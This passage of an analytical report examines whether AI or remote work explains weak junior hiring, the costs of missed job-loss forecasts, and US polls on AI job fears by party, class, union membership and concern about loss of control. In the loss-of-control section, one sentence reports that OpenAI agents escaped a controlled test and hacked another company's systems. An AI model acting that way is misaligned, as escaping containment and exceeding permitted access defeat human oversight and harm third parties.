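In an economy with 160 million jobs, that is about 608,000, or roughly 14,000 a month over the 43 months from November 2022 to June 2026. By comparison, the government revised its estimate of job growth for August 2026 by 53,000. Low unemployment is therefore good evidence against the claim that AI has already caused mass joblessness, but poor evidence about how people in their first jobs are faring.

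### Remote work as a rival explanation

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that economists may have mistaken the effects of remote work for those of AI. The jobs most exposed to AI are largely jobs that people can do from home. The correlation between rankings of jobs by AI exposure and by suitability for remote work is 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Software developers are near the top of both rankings, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom.

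Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires from résumé data and 407 million job postings in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Tested alone, AI exposure predicted that the junior share of new hires would fall by around 5 percentage points more in high-exposure occupations than in low-exposure ones. Remote-work exposure alone predicted about the same. When they tested both together, the remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

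Forklightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* compares junior hiring in occupations that rank differently on suitability for remote work and exposure to AI. Lawyers, for example, can work from home more easily than receptionists, whose jobs are relatively more exposed to AI. It reports that junior hiring fell more in jobs that, like law, are better suited to remote work.

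The proposed mechanism is that remote work makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning, so companies prefer experienced workers. Training a beginner takes up senior employees' time at first, and the company hopes to benefit later. Lambert and Schindler estimate that by 2025 the mix of newly hired financial analysts had shifted from junior to senior by about five percentage points, relative to carpenters.

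New York Fed researchers estimated in Liberty Street Economics' *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026) that remote work explains 64 percent of the recent increase in unemployment among young college graduates. The timing of the hiring decline gives their explanation some support. Harvard economist David Deming said in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared.

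The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to unions, also doubts that AI is driving the weak job market for young people. Its *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen over three years among young people both with and without degrees, even though those without degrees are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

The gap that Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found persists when they account for remote work, and it kept widening through the middle of 2026. Remote work also does not obviously explain why employment fell where people use AI to automate tasks but held up where they use it for assistance. Lambert and Schindler, whose data end in 2025, do not rule out strong effects from AI. Remote work may have started the decline, and AI may be prolonging it. Running Lambert and Schindler's test on more recent data would help settle the question.

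Recent graduates are struggling more, whatever the cause. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites New York Fed figures for the second quarter of 2026 that put their unemployment rate at 5.6 percent and their underemployment rate at 42 percent. Underemployed graduates have jobs that do not usually require a degree. Conversable Economist's *The job market for recent college graduates* (2026) observes that the unemployment gap between recent graduates and all graduates seems to be widening, but that the figures do not show a "job apocalypse".

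### What missed predictions have cost

Geoffrey Hinton made the most famous failed forecast about AI and jobs. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals use AI to help read scans and still struggle to hire enough radiologists. American radiology programs offered a record number of training places in 2025. That year, Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

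His mistake resembles the one in the Sanders report. Besides reading images, radiologists consult with other doctors and perform procedures. Hospitals can also order more scans when software makes reading them faster.

Hinton kept his audience despite his error about radiologists. He won a Nobel Prize in 2024, and Sanders cited him on the Senate floor in December 2026. Opponents of AI warnings often bring up the radiologists, but the people most likely to have been harmed by such predictions were those who took them seriously. In a survey of Canadian medical students a few years after Hinton's prediction, about one in six of those who would otherwise have ranked radiology first said anxiety about AI had put them off it.

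The left has made this kind of mistake before. In 1964 a group of activists and scholars wrote to President Lyndon Johnson that computers and automation were breaking the link between work and income, and called for a guaranteed income. Unemployment, then above 5 percent, fell below 4 percent within two years, helped by a tax cut and the Vietnam War. The prediction had no firm deadline, so its supporters could keep saying it would eventually come true.

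A deadline in a forecast makes people pay attention and lets them check the claim later. Leaving it out protects the speaker but gives listeners no reason to act now. Amodei set a deadline but gave no probability, so in 2030 he could fairly say that he had only described a possibility, while politicians who repeat the forecast as a certainty could not.

### Research on false alarms

Much of the research on false alarms concerns weather warnings, and its results conflict. In a 2009 paper, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornado casualties across the United States with the share of earlier warnings in each area that were false. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent. This fits the "cry wolf" theory that people stop responding to warnings after too many false alarms.

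JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues questioned the theory in 2019 after surveying more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. Residents' beliefs about how often warnings were false did not match their counties' actual records, and those records did not predict whether residents said they would take shelter. Reported intentions are weaker evidence than deaths, but the survey suggests that many people do not keep track of false warnings.

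In a laboratory experiment published in 2015, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked participants to decide whether to salt a town's roads before a possible freeze. Participants who received many false alarms followed the advice less often and made worse decisions. Telling them the probability of freezing improved both.

Job-loss warnings may not be comparable to tornado warnings. A tornado warning expires in under an hour, and people in some counties hear several a year. Amodei's forecast takes five years to expire, and few voters will remember the date. But his political opponents can remind them, and can use a missed forecast to discredit his other warnings. Sacks was already dismissing fears of job loss and of runaway AI together in August 2025, before any deadline had passed. On the other hand, good employment figures may not reassure people who distrust official statements, especially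 since Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2025 after a weak jobs report.

The experiment on icy roads suggests that forecasters should give probabilities. A forecast such as "There is a one-in-five chance that unemployment will pass 10 percent by 2030" would lose less credibility in a good job market than a prediction stated as certain, though it would be much less effective in a campaign speech.

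### The cost of waiting for clear data

Defenders of early warnings point out that labor statistics describe the past. By the time displacement clearly shows up in the unemployment rate, many workers will already have lost their jobs, and Congress will only then begin to debate a response. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* updates the payroll figures for young workers because trends in particular groups can show where the wider economy is heading.

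Trade with China is the strongest precedent. Imports rose rapidly after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The study that did most to persuade economists of the damage to manufacturing towns, by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, came out in 2013, after many of the factories had closed. A slow decline in entry-level hiring could do similar harm, since people who start work in a bad job market often earn less for years, and companies that train no juniors eventually run short of experienced staff.

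This is a good argument for measures that cost little if the warning turns out to be wrong. Wyden's proposal to extend unemployment benefits if the jobless rate jumps doesn't depend on a forecast, because it pays the extra money only after the losses occur. Better data collection is also cheap. It is a weaker argument for a ban on driverless trucks or a large tax on automation, which would impose costs whether or not mass displacement followed.

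Acting early also risks treating the wrong cause. If remote work is keeping young people out of office jobs, better supervision and more days in the office would help them, but a tax on AI would not. Lambert and Schindler see their result as a reason for optimism because companies can learn to train people remotely. They say the remedies would have to be more dramatic if AI is the main cause.

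## Polls on fear of AI job loss by party, class and union household

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, although national employment figures do not yet show large losses. Far fewer expect to lose their own jobs. Democrats are more pessimistic than Republicans about the job market, but in some polls that ask workers about their own jobs, the two parties' answers are nearly the same. Very few published polls separate union households from others.

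### What the national polls found

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults on June 22–28, 2026. Pew asked how AI would affect the number of U.S. jobs over the next 20 years. Seventy-one percent said there would be fewer jobs, up from 64 percent in 2024, and 5 percent said there would be more. The share expecting fewer jobs rose most among adults under 30, from 61 to 73 percent.

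Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults on March 19–23, asked whether advances in AI were likely to increase the number of job opportunities, decrease it or make little difference, with no time limit. Seventy percent expected a decrease, up from 56 percent in April 2025. Two pollsters using different methods and wording got nearly the same result, so the result probably doesn't depend on how either of them asked.

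Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 4,531 adults over six days ending June 8, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). Fifty-three percent worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, 37 percent did not, and the rest were unsure or gave no answer. Sixty-one percent of Democrats were worried, compared with 47 percent of Republicans. Worry was fairly even across age, gender and education.

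Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters on April 17–20 whether AI helps or hurts various parts of life. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that 56 percent said AI hurts US job creation and 21 percent said it helps. Voters were less negative about their own lives, where 30 percent said AI hurts and 26 percent said it helps.

In the same poll, 43 percent of voters had a favorable opinion of AI and 54 percent an unfavorable one. Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement were among the most favorable groups, at 57 percent, compared with 53 percent of all Republicans. Hawley and Bannon are therefore warning an audience in which most people like AI, though a voter can like AI and still want limits on how employers use it.

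Smith (2026), in *Majority of voters say risks of AI outweigh the benefits*, reported similar views in an NBC News poll from March. Fifty-seven percent of registered voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and 34 percent thought the opposite. Voters rated neither party well on AI policy. The question about risks and benefits did not mention jobs, so the poll is better evidence of AI's unpopularity than of fear of unemployment.

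### How the wording changes the answer

How worried people seem depends heavily on whose job the question is about. In the Quinnipiac poll, 70 percent of adults expected fewer job opportunities, but only 30 percent of employed respondents were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. Nearly half were not concerned at all.

These answers are compatible. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who expected fewer jobs would be right, and nine in ten workers would still have their jobs. But a politician who cites the 70 percent as the share of Americans afraid of losing their own jobs is wrong by a wide margin.

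Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* shows how much the answers vary even within one survey. Blue Rose, a polling firm that works for Democrats, questioned 6,594 people through online panels in March 2026. It asked how concerned they were about each of these:

- The government having no plan to protect workers from AI job losses: 79 percent concerned
- Young people finding fewer job openings because of AI: 79 percent
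- AI eliminating whole industries faster than new ones appear: 77 percent
- AI driving down wages "for people like you": 72 percent
- The respondent or a family member losing a job to AI in the next year: 56 percent
- The respondent or a family member losing a job in the next year, with no cause given: 52 percent

The 79 percent who worried about the missing plan include people who simply distrust the government. Someone could think AI job losses are unlikely and still worry that nobody has prepared for them. The question also presupposes that AI will cause job losses.

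In the last two results, the share of people concerned about losing a job to AI was four points higher than the share concerned about losing one for any reason. This is odd, because the second risk includes the first. The difference is probably too large to be chance in a sample of this size.

A 1993 study by Eric Johnson and his colleagues found a similar effect in insurance. People would pay more for flight insurance covering terrorism than for insurance covering death from any cause. A specific, vivid threat is easier to imagine than a general one, so naming AI in a question seems to add some worry. The 56 percent probably measures people's feelings about AI as well as their expectations about work. It isn't a forecast, since nothing in the employment figures suggested that close to half of American families would lose a job within a year.

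Blue Rose got different answers to two general questions. Respondents were 18 percent optimistic and 39 percent pessimistic about the long-term impact of AI on society, but 44 percent optimistic and 41 percent pessimistic about the future development of AI. Part of the difference may come from the answer options, because 29 percent chose "not sure" on the first question.

On March 10, Blue Rose also asked 2,716 people how much they trusted leaders in government and the technology industry on AI's economic effects. When those leaders said AI would not cause widespread job losses, 26 percent trusted them at least somewhat and 67 percent distrusted them. When they said AI would create economic productivity that benefits everyone, 36 percent trusted them and 56 percent did not. These statements are close to the administration's case. The results suggest that only a minority believes Vance's promise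 of shared gains, and a smaller minority believes Sacks's denial of mass job losses. But the question mentioned "leaders", so respondents may have been reacting to politicians and executives as much as to the claims.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, attacked the Blue Rose report in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026). ITIF called it a Democratic messaging document because the report ends by identifying which messages about AI raise support for Democrats. It considered the question design the report's most basic fault.

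A poll taken to help a campaign can still be accurate, because a campaign that wants to win has reason to measure opinion correctly. The risk is that the sponsor will ask or publish selectively. Blue Rose asked about lower wages, vanishing industries and an unprepared government, but its list has no matching questions about what people hope to gain from AI. ITIF has interests too, since its funders would pay for many of the policies that Blue Rose tested.

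### How large the party gap is

In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) studied partisan differences at work using the Gallup Workforce Panel, a large recurring survey of American employees. Gallup asked workers how likely it was that technology or AI would eliminate their job within five years. 14.1 percent of Democrats and 13.1 percent of Republicans said it was somewhat or very likely.

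ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports a different result from a 2026 survey, in which 41 percent of employed Americans were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI. That included 50 percent of Democrats and 32 percent of Republicans.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will mean fewer job opportunities (Quinnipiac University) | 78% | 61% | 17 |
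| AI could put someone in the household out of work (Reuters) | 61% | 47% | 14 |
| Workers worried about losing their job or hours to AI (ScienceBlog) | 50% | 32% | 18 |
| Workers concerned that AI may make their job obsolete (Quinnipiac University) | 24% | 26% | −2 |
| Workers who think technology or AI will likely eliminate their job within five years (Bloom and Makridis) | 14% | 13% | 1 |

To read the table properly, one has to know how precise each figure is. A poll's margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of people interviewed, so a group a quarter the size of the sample has twice the margin. Quinnipiac's margin for its 800 employed respondents is 4.3 points. If 200 of them were Democrats and 200 were Republicans, each party's figure could be off by about 8.6 points:

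4.3 × √(800 ÷ 200) = 8.6

The margin of error for the difference between the parties is even larger, about 12 points (8.6 × √2), so the 2-point Republican lead is consistent with no gap or with Democrats being 10 points more worried.

The Gallup data are much stronger because they include more than 10,000 answers to this question. The 1-point difference is not statistically significant, and Bloom and Makridis's figures imply that the true gap is unlikely to exceed about 3 points. The paper's abstract says that Democrats report greater displacement risk, but the text more fairly describes the gap as small and imprecise.

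The 14-point gap in the Reuters poll is too large to be noise. If around 1,500 respondents came from each party, the margin of error on the difference would be about 5 points. So Democrats are more worried when the question is about AI's threat to a household.

The 18-point gap in the ScienceBlog survey is harder to reconcile with Gallup's, since both surveys asked workers about their own situation. One possible reason for the difference is that losing some hours is less serious and more common than losing a job. Another is that asking whether people are "worried" measures a feeling, while asking "how likely" something is measures an expectation. If the second explanation is right, Democrats and Republicans differ mostly in how they feel about AI and much less in what they expect to happen to them.

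### Whether exposure explains the gap

A natural explanation is that Democrats do more of the work that AI can do. In the Gallup data, 57 percent of Democratic workers have at least a college degree, compared with 30 percent of Republicans, and degree holders are more likely to have desk jobs. By late 2025, 27.8 percent of Democrats and 22.5 percent of Republicans were using AI at work at least a few times a week.

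Bloom and Makridis measured occupational exposure with an index that runs from 0 to 1. A task counts fully if a model like GPT-4 could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need additional software to do so. In the last quarter of 2025, the average score was 0.459 for Democrats' occupations and 0.433 for Republicans'. When the economists compared people with similar education in the same industries, the difference in exposure nearly disappeared, and the difference in AI use disappeared completely. When they also accounted for occupation, Democrats were slightly less likely than Republicans to use AI often.

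This explains why Democrats use AI more, but it explains little of why they fear it more. Suppose that worry rose in exact proportion to exposure. Starting from the 47 percent of Republicans who worried in the Reuters poll, the Democratic figure would be

47 × (0.459 ÷ 0.433) ≈ 50 percent

That gives a gap of 3 points, but the actual gap was 14. Reuters found worry spread evenly across education levels, so the Democrats' larger share of graduates cannot explain much of the gap. Republican workers are also more likely to be married, 67 percent against 50, which should give them more jobs in the household to worry about.

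### Beliefs about who loses, and who is president

Another explanation is people's beliefs about how AI affects the economy. Borwein, Magistro and Alvarez asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians whether AI would replace or complement workers and how it would affect consumers. They then grouped respondents by the pattern of their answers, using a statistical method called latent class analysis.

The polling company YouGov ran the survey in November 2023, according to Magistro (2026), in *Mapping the Mindsets*. It produced four groups:

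- "Complementers" think AI will enhance what workers can do.
- "Substituters" think it will replace them.
- "Skeptics" doubt that it will have the effects people promise.
- "Uncertains" don't know.

People who saw AI as a threat were more likely to support policies that delay job loss than policies that help workers adapt to it. Magistro lists automation taxes, immigration restrictions and heavy regulation of AI among the measures favored by "Substituters", who expect AI to replace workers. The list combines automation taxes, a labor-left policy, with immigration restrictions, a populist-right one. People who expect AI to complement workers prefer retraining and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a lower-paying job.

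These beliefs already divided voters along party lines in 2023. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports the conclusion that politicians could easily exploit the division. Even if Democrats fear AI because they believe it replaces workers, that doesn't explain why more of them than Republicans believe it. People may instead take their beliefs about AI from politicians they already support. A single survey can't distinguish between these possibilities. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes a follow-up that should help, with four surveys of 2,000 people over 18 months.

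The timing of changes in the party gap suggests that politics affects concern about AI a good deal. When Pew began asking in 2021 whether people were more concerned or excited about AI in daily life, Republicans were more concerned than Democrats. By 2025, about half of each party was more concerned than excited. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 49 percent of Democrats were very concerned about AI, compared with 28 percent of Republicans. Over those five years, Trump returned to office, embraced the AI industry and appeared with its executives, while Republicans did not move into safer occupations.

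Political scientists have long observed that voters judge the economy more kindly when their own party holds the presidency. In December 2025, Blue Rose found that 83 percent of Kamala Harris voters said life had become less affordable over the past year, compared with 40 percent of Trump voters. Someone who thinks the economy is getting worse under Trump will easily believe that AI is about to make it worse still. If this explanation is right, part of the gap in worry about AI could close or reverse under a Democratic president, and Democrats' greater worry would be a poor guide to how many of them are in danger of losing their jobs.

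### What each party's voters want done

The parties disagree more about the size of the threat than about remedies. Blue Rose asked whether the government's more important priority should be to fund new jobs and basic benefits for workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limited tech companies' profits. The alternative was to give those companies incentives to keep innovating and outcompete the rest of the world, even if they profited while eliminating American jobs.

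| Priority | All | Harris voters | Swing voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help for displaced workers | 58% | 67% | 56% | 50% |
| Incentives for tech companies | 20% | 15% | 23% | 24% |
| Not sure | 22% | 18% | 21% | 26% |

Trump voters chose help for workers over innovation by two to one, which supports Hawley's message more than the MAGA movement's favorable opinion of AI does. The question's wording helped produce this result, because respondents could choose innovation only by accepting a description of companies that profit while cutting American jobs. A supporter of the administration's policy would say that innovation creates jobs.

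Harris and Trump voters also agree less about what companies owe. Sixty-four percent of Harris voters said tech companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should be financially responsible for the jobs it eliminates, compared with 46 percent of Trump voters. Twenty-two percent of Trump voters and 8 percent of Harris voters wanted no government intervention against AI job losses.

Most Harris and Trump voters prefer ensuring new jobs for displaced workers to giving people money directly. In a Blue Rose poll, 57 percent of Harris voters chose jobs and 21 percent chose money, compared with 51 and 13 percent of Trump voters. When the firm asked how to pay for a program to protect workers, both groups preferred taxing the companies that profit most from AI to taxing fortunes above $50 million. But respondents had no option to reject both taxes, and 29 percent of Trump voters said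 they weren't sure.

In an experiment described by Northeastern University, Magistro and her colleagues showed people in the United States and Canada a scenario in which either AI or offshoring disrupted the economy, then asked them to rate possible policies. Across party lines, respondents rated retraining for AI-related job loss far above the alternatives. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that people who feel threatened prefer to delay job loss. Many people would probably accept retraining as a second-best once the job is gone, and supporting it in a survey requires nothing of them.

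The parties sound more different when people answer in their own words. *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* (Change Research, 2026) surveyed 2,702 registered voters on April 3–7 and asked what people should do for a living and a sense of purpose if AI does more of the work. Nearly 1,000 wrote an answer. Skilled trades were the most common theme among Republicans, at about twice the Democratic rate. "AI will never turn a wrench," one Republican woman wrote. Democrats proposed a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, about seven times as often as Republicans. Across both parties, the most common answer was work that depends on human contact, such as nursing, teaching and therapy.

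### Class

Pollsters measure class in several ways, and the result depends on which they use. In Quinnipiac's poll, 71 percent of white-collar and 73 percent of blue-collar workers expected AI to reduce job opportunities. But 32 percent of white-collar workers were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, compared with 22 percent of blue-collar workers. Sixty percent of blue-collar workers were not concerned at all, compared with 41 percent of white-collar workers. Even with samples of perhaps 400 in each group, that 19-point difference is too large to be due to chance.

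Blue-collar workers agree that AI threatens jobs, but many think the jobs at risk are other people's, which is awkward for a populist message built around truckers and factory workers. These workers may be right for now, since chatbots can do office tasks such as drafting memos but not manual work such as repairing boilers. They could change their minds if self-driving trucks become common.

Worry about one's own job followed a different pattern by income than by occupation. The share who worried was 30 to 32 percent in households earning under $50,000, $50,000 to $100,000, and $100,000 to $200,000, and 21 percent in those earning more. Poorer workers were less likely to expect AI to benefit them. In a poll by Ipsos and the liberal group Groundwork Collaborative, 40 percent of people earning $100,000 or more expected AI to make their jobs better, compared with 19 percent of those earning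 under $50,000, according to Semafor's *AI exacerbates class divide, progressive poll shows*. An earlier Fox News poll also found that voters with household incomes below $50,000 were less likely to call AI good for their current job. Among all employed voters, 51 percent called it good for their current job, but only 43 percent called it good for their long-term career.

Two organizations that want more help for workers have polled working-class people specifically. Working Families Power, which is allied with the progressive Working Families Party, commissioned a 2026 survey of 2,511 working-class registered voters. According to The New Republic, it defined the working class by income, education, type of work, home ownership and whether people had savings. This is better than the usual method of counting everyone without a degree, which would include a wealthy contractor and leave out an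 indebted teaching assistant.

Seventy-three percent of these voters were concerned that AI would lead to job losses in the United States. That is close to the share of all adults who expected fewer jobs in the Pew and Quinnipiac polls, so working-class voters do not seem unusual on this point, though the questions were not identical and the survey had no middle-class respondents for comparison. Sixty-two percent worried that AI could affect their own job, their household's income or the jobs of people close to them. This is higher than the 53 percent in the Reuters poll, but the question covered far more people and included lower income as well as lost work.

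Large majorities supported the policies in the poll. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* reported that 84 percent supported free training for workers displaced by AI and 79 percent supported making companies share AI's productivity gains. The least popular proposal, a tax on large companies that replace workers with AI, got 69 percent. The New Republic reports that 73 percent agreed with a statement contrasting AI that works "for working people" with AI that makes billionaires richer, though that statement would be hard to disagree with, whatever one thinks about AI. Ravi Mangla, a spokesperson for the sponsor, concluded that AI might be "the biggest political realignment issue of our lifetime". The poll can't support so large a claim, because it asked voters whether they wanted a list of benefits without asking them to give up anything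 else in return.

The other sponsor was Merit America, a nonprofit that trains workers. With the polling company HarrisX, it surveyed 3,048 lower-wage workers online from October 28 to November 11, 2025. According to Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs*, 49 percent thought they could lose their job to AI, and 56 percent thought they might have to change jobs. A few months later, Quinnipiac's comparable figure for households with incomes under $50,000 was 30 percent. Some of the difference must come from the wording, because people can agree that they "could" lose a job without being concerned about it. In the Merit America survey, 86 percent said they would take part in free training, which Merit America provides, and 70 percent said they would stop the development of AI that could eliminate a lot of jobs, a much more drastic step than training.

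Training and income support may also fail to address part of what people fear losing. For *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United States, Britain, Denmark and India about why they work. Only 26 percent valued their job mainly for the pay and benefits. A third valued it for purpose, learning or a sense of contributing to society, and others for companionship or status. These motives were spread evenly across income levels and between white- and blue-collar workers. One worker in five said they would not leave their job even for a guaranteed income of 120 percent of their salary.

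This partly supports Hawley's argument that a check cannot replace work, for office workers as much as for truckers. However, most people said they would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their current salary. Jacobs also found that workers who expected AI to harm their industry were more pessimistic about politics and more likely to call the system rigged, especially if they valued their jobs for reasons other than pay. Here too, it is unclear which attitude came first. Google DeepMind, an AI developer with which Jacobs is affiliated, supported the research, although the conclusion does not serve the company's interests.

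### Union households

Whether union members fear AI more than other workers is largely unknown. Quinnipiac's published tables break the answers down by party, sex, education, generation, income and type of job, but not by union membership. Reuters and Pew reported no union figures with the results described here. Working Families Power is an ally of organized labor, but coverage of its survey doesn't give separate figures for union members either.

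The best available source is a poll that David Binder Research conducted for the AFL-CIO in April 2026. People's World's *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI* reports a sample of 1,164 registered voters, including an oversample of 364 union members. To measure a small group's views more precisely, pollsters oversample it by interviewing more of its members than a random sample would contain, then give those members less weight in the overall result.

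*Over 9 in 10 Favor Pro-Worker AI Agenda* contains the only comparison involving union households that the AFL-CIO published. It reports whether different groups see AI at work more as a matter of privacy or of freedom. Independents leaned strongly toward privacy, at +61 against +22 for freedom, while Latino voters leaned toward freedom. Union households scored +62 on privacy and +61 on freedom, so the two ideas appealed to them almost equally. These scores may help union organizers choose a message, but they don't measure how many members expect to lose their jobs.

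Among voters in general, 92 percent said society must confront AI's threat to jobs, and 95 percent wanted a human to make the final decision on matters affecting individual workers' employment. Democrats and Republicans were only 3 to 6 points apart on transparency, human oversight and a voice for workers. Thirty-eight percent of voters rated unions positively on AI and 12 percent negatively. Positive ratings were 17 percent for the Democratic Party, 10 percent for the Republicans and 6 percent for employers. Unions have a clear lead, but People's World is right that their positive rating is well short of a majority. The AFL-CIO presents it as overwhelming trust.

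These results also call for caution because their sponsor, the AFL-CIO, was testing its own AI program. Almost everyone will agree that employers should tell workers when AI is monitoring them if the question mentions no drawbacks. The party gap on such questions is small partly because nearly all respondents agree. The small gap does not show that Republican voters would support the same measures in a bill that unions backed and Trump opposed.

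Ordinary polls are poorly suited to filling the gap because they include few union households. If one respondent in six lives in a union household, a survey of 1,000 voters includes about 167 of them, with a margin of error of nearly 8 points. The AFL-CIO's sample of 364 union members still has a margin of about 5 points, and a comparison with everyone else in the sample would miss any difference smaller than about 6. Union households also vary. One may include a longshoreman whose contract bans fully automated terminals, and another a nonunion office worker married to a unionized teacher. There is little reason to expect these two workers to fear AI equally.

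Union members may feel safer than nonunion workers because their contracts protect them, or they may worry more because their unions keep warning them about AI. If Gallup also asked about union membership in its workforce survey, which includes a question on job elimination, the sample would be large enough to compare the two groups with some precision.

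## How job loss ranks against loss of control in public concern

Job loss and loss of control each worry a majority of Americans when pollsters ask about them separately. Job loss ranks well ahead of human extinction when polls compare the two, and voters rank AI as a whole below most other issues. Published polls give little direct evidence on whether the same people worry about both job loss and loss of control.

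### Two worries at similar levels

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which looks for ways to mobilize the public on AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that 57 percent of them were concerned about AI's effect on jobs. It puts concern about loss of control at around 60 percent, but that figure is a rough summary of several polls, including Seismic's own and a 2023 British government survey, and is too imprecise to show which worry is more common.

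In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Few poll questions match the definition of loss of control this closely. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covered an October AP-NORC poll in which 8 in 10 adults wanted AI kept under human control, though hardly anyone would want the opposite.

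Blue Rose Research asked in January 2026 whether AI would be mostly beneficial or mostly harmful to people if it became more intelligent than humans. Sixty-nine percent expected mostly harm and 17 percent mostly benefit. The question is hypothetical, so the answers don't show how many people expect such AI. It also doesn't specify the kind of harm, so someone who imagined software taking every job could answer "mostly harmful" without thinking about loss of control.

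### The same people rating several harms

A better comparison asks the same people to rate several harms on one scale. ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos did this in October 2026. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, these shares of Americans saw a "high risk" of each outcome as AI grows:

- AI hacking secure computer systems: 73 percent
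- The elimination of many jobs: 65 percent
- People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI: 62 percent
- More economic inequality: 54 percent
- Human extinction: 33 percent

Job loss scored about twice as high as extinction. But extinction is only the worst possible result of losing control, and the top-ranked concern may be a milder one. Over the summer, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Respondents who remembered that incident were rating a loss of control, and they ranked it above job loss. Others may have pictured criminals using AI, which is misuse rather than loss of control.

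The item about making decisions mostly concerns dependence, though it sounds like loss of control. A chatbot that did exactly what its users asked could still leave them unable to think for themselves.

Majorities in both parties saw a high risk of job losses, but 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. A speaker who moves from job losses to extinction therefore loses a larger share of a Republican audience than of a Democratic one.

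### The poll behind the 60 percent claim

An opinion essay in Common Dreams claimed that over 60 percent of Americans, including 60 percent of Trump supporters, think AI could destroy humanity. The numbers match a poll that the London research firm Public First conducted for Politico on September 13–15, 2026. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary that 63 percent say AI "could destroy humanity one day".

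The 63 percent combines three answers. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives them for all 2,064 adults and by 2024 presidential vote:

| Risk that AI destroys humanity | All | Trump voters | Harris voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain to happen | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Significant risk | 20% | 17% | 26% |
| Moderate risk | 26% | 27% | 29% |
| Total | 63% | 61% | 72% |

Another 15 percent saw a very small risk and 7 percent saw none, according to Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją*, a Polish report on the poll.

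The claim is therefore accurate as long as it includes the word "could". Saying that 60 percent of Trump voters expect AI to destroy humanity would be wrong, because the largest group among them chose "moderate risk". Excluding that answer lowers the total to 34 percent of Trump voters and 43 percent of Harris voters.

Many people who see a risk from AI don't favor a pause in its development, the most obvious remedy. In the same poll, 48 percent favored a pause and 31 percent favored continuing. Since 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk, at least 15 percent of Americans saw one but did not choose a pause.

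Heavy news coverage may have raised the poll's figures. An Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned over the danger of extinction shortly before the poll, and Amodei had called for slower development the day before it began. The Straits Times reports that 69 percent of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20 had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown.

It probably didn't create them, however. In a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by Business Insider, 61 percent of American adults said AI posed an existential threat to humanity, including 70 percent of Trump voters and 60 percent of Biden voters. The 2026 poll has the order reversed. The two polls asked different questions, but wording alone would explain the reversal only if it pushed the two parties' voters in opposite directions. Party loyalty seems to affect fear of extinction much as it affects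 fear about jobs.

Politico later repeated the poll in other Western countries. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report, says that more than half of adults in each of six countries, including the United States, saw AI as at least a moderate risk to humanity. More respondents also expected AI to destroy jobs than to create them.

### Why estimates of extinction fear differ

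Other pollsters have worded the question about extinction differently, with very different results. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025) reports on an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov survey of 1,770 adults. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran from May 29 to June 3, 2026.

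| Reported in | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Blaze | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Android Central | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Pulse of NH | High risk of human extinction | 33% |
| Jain | Likely that humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% |

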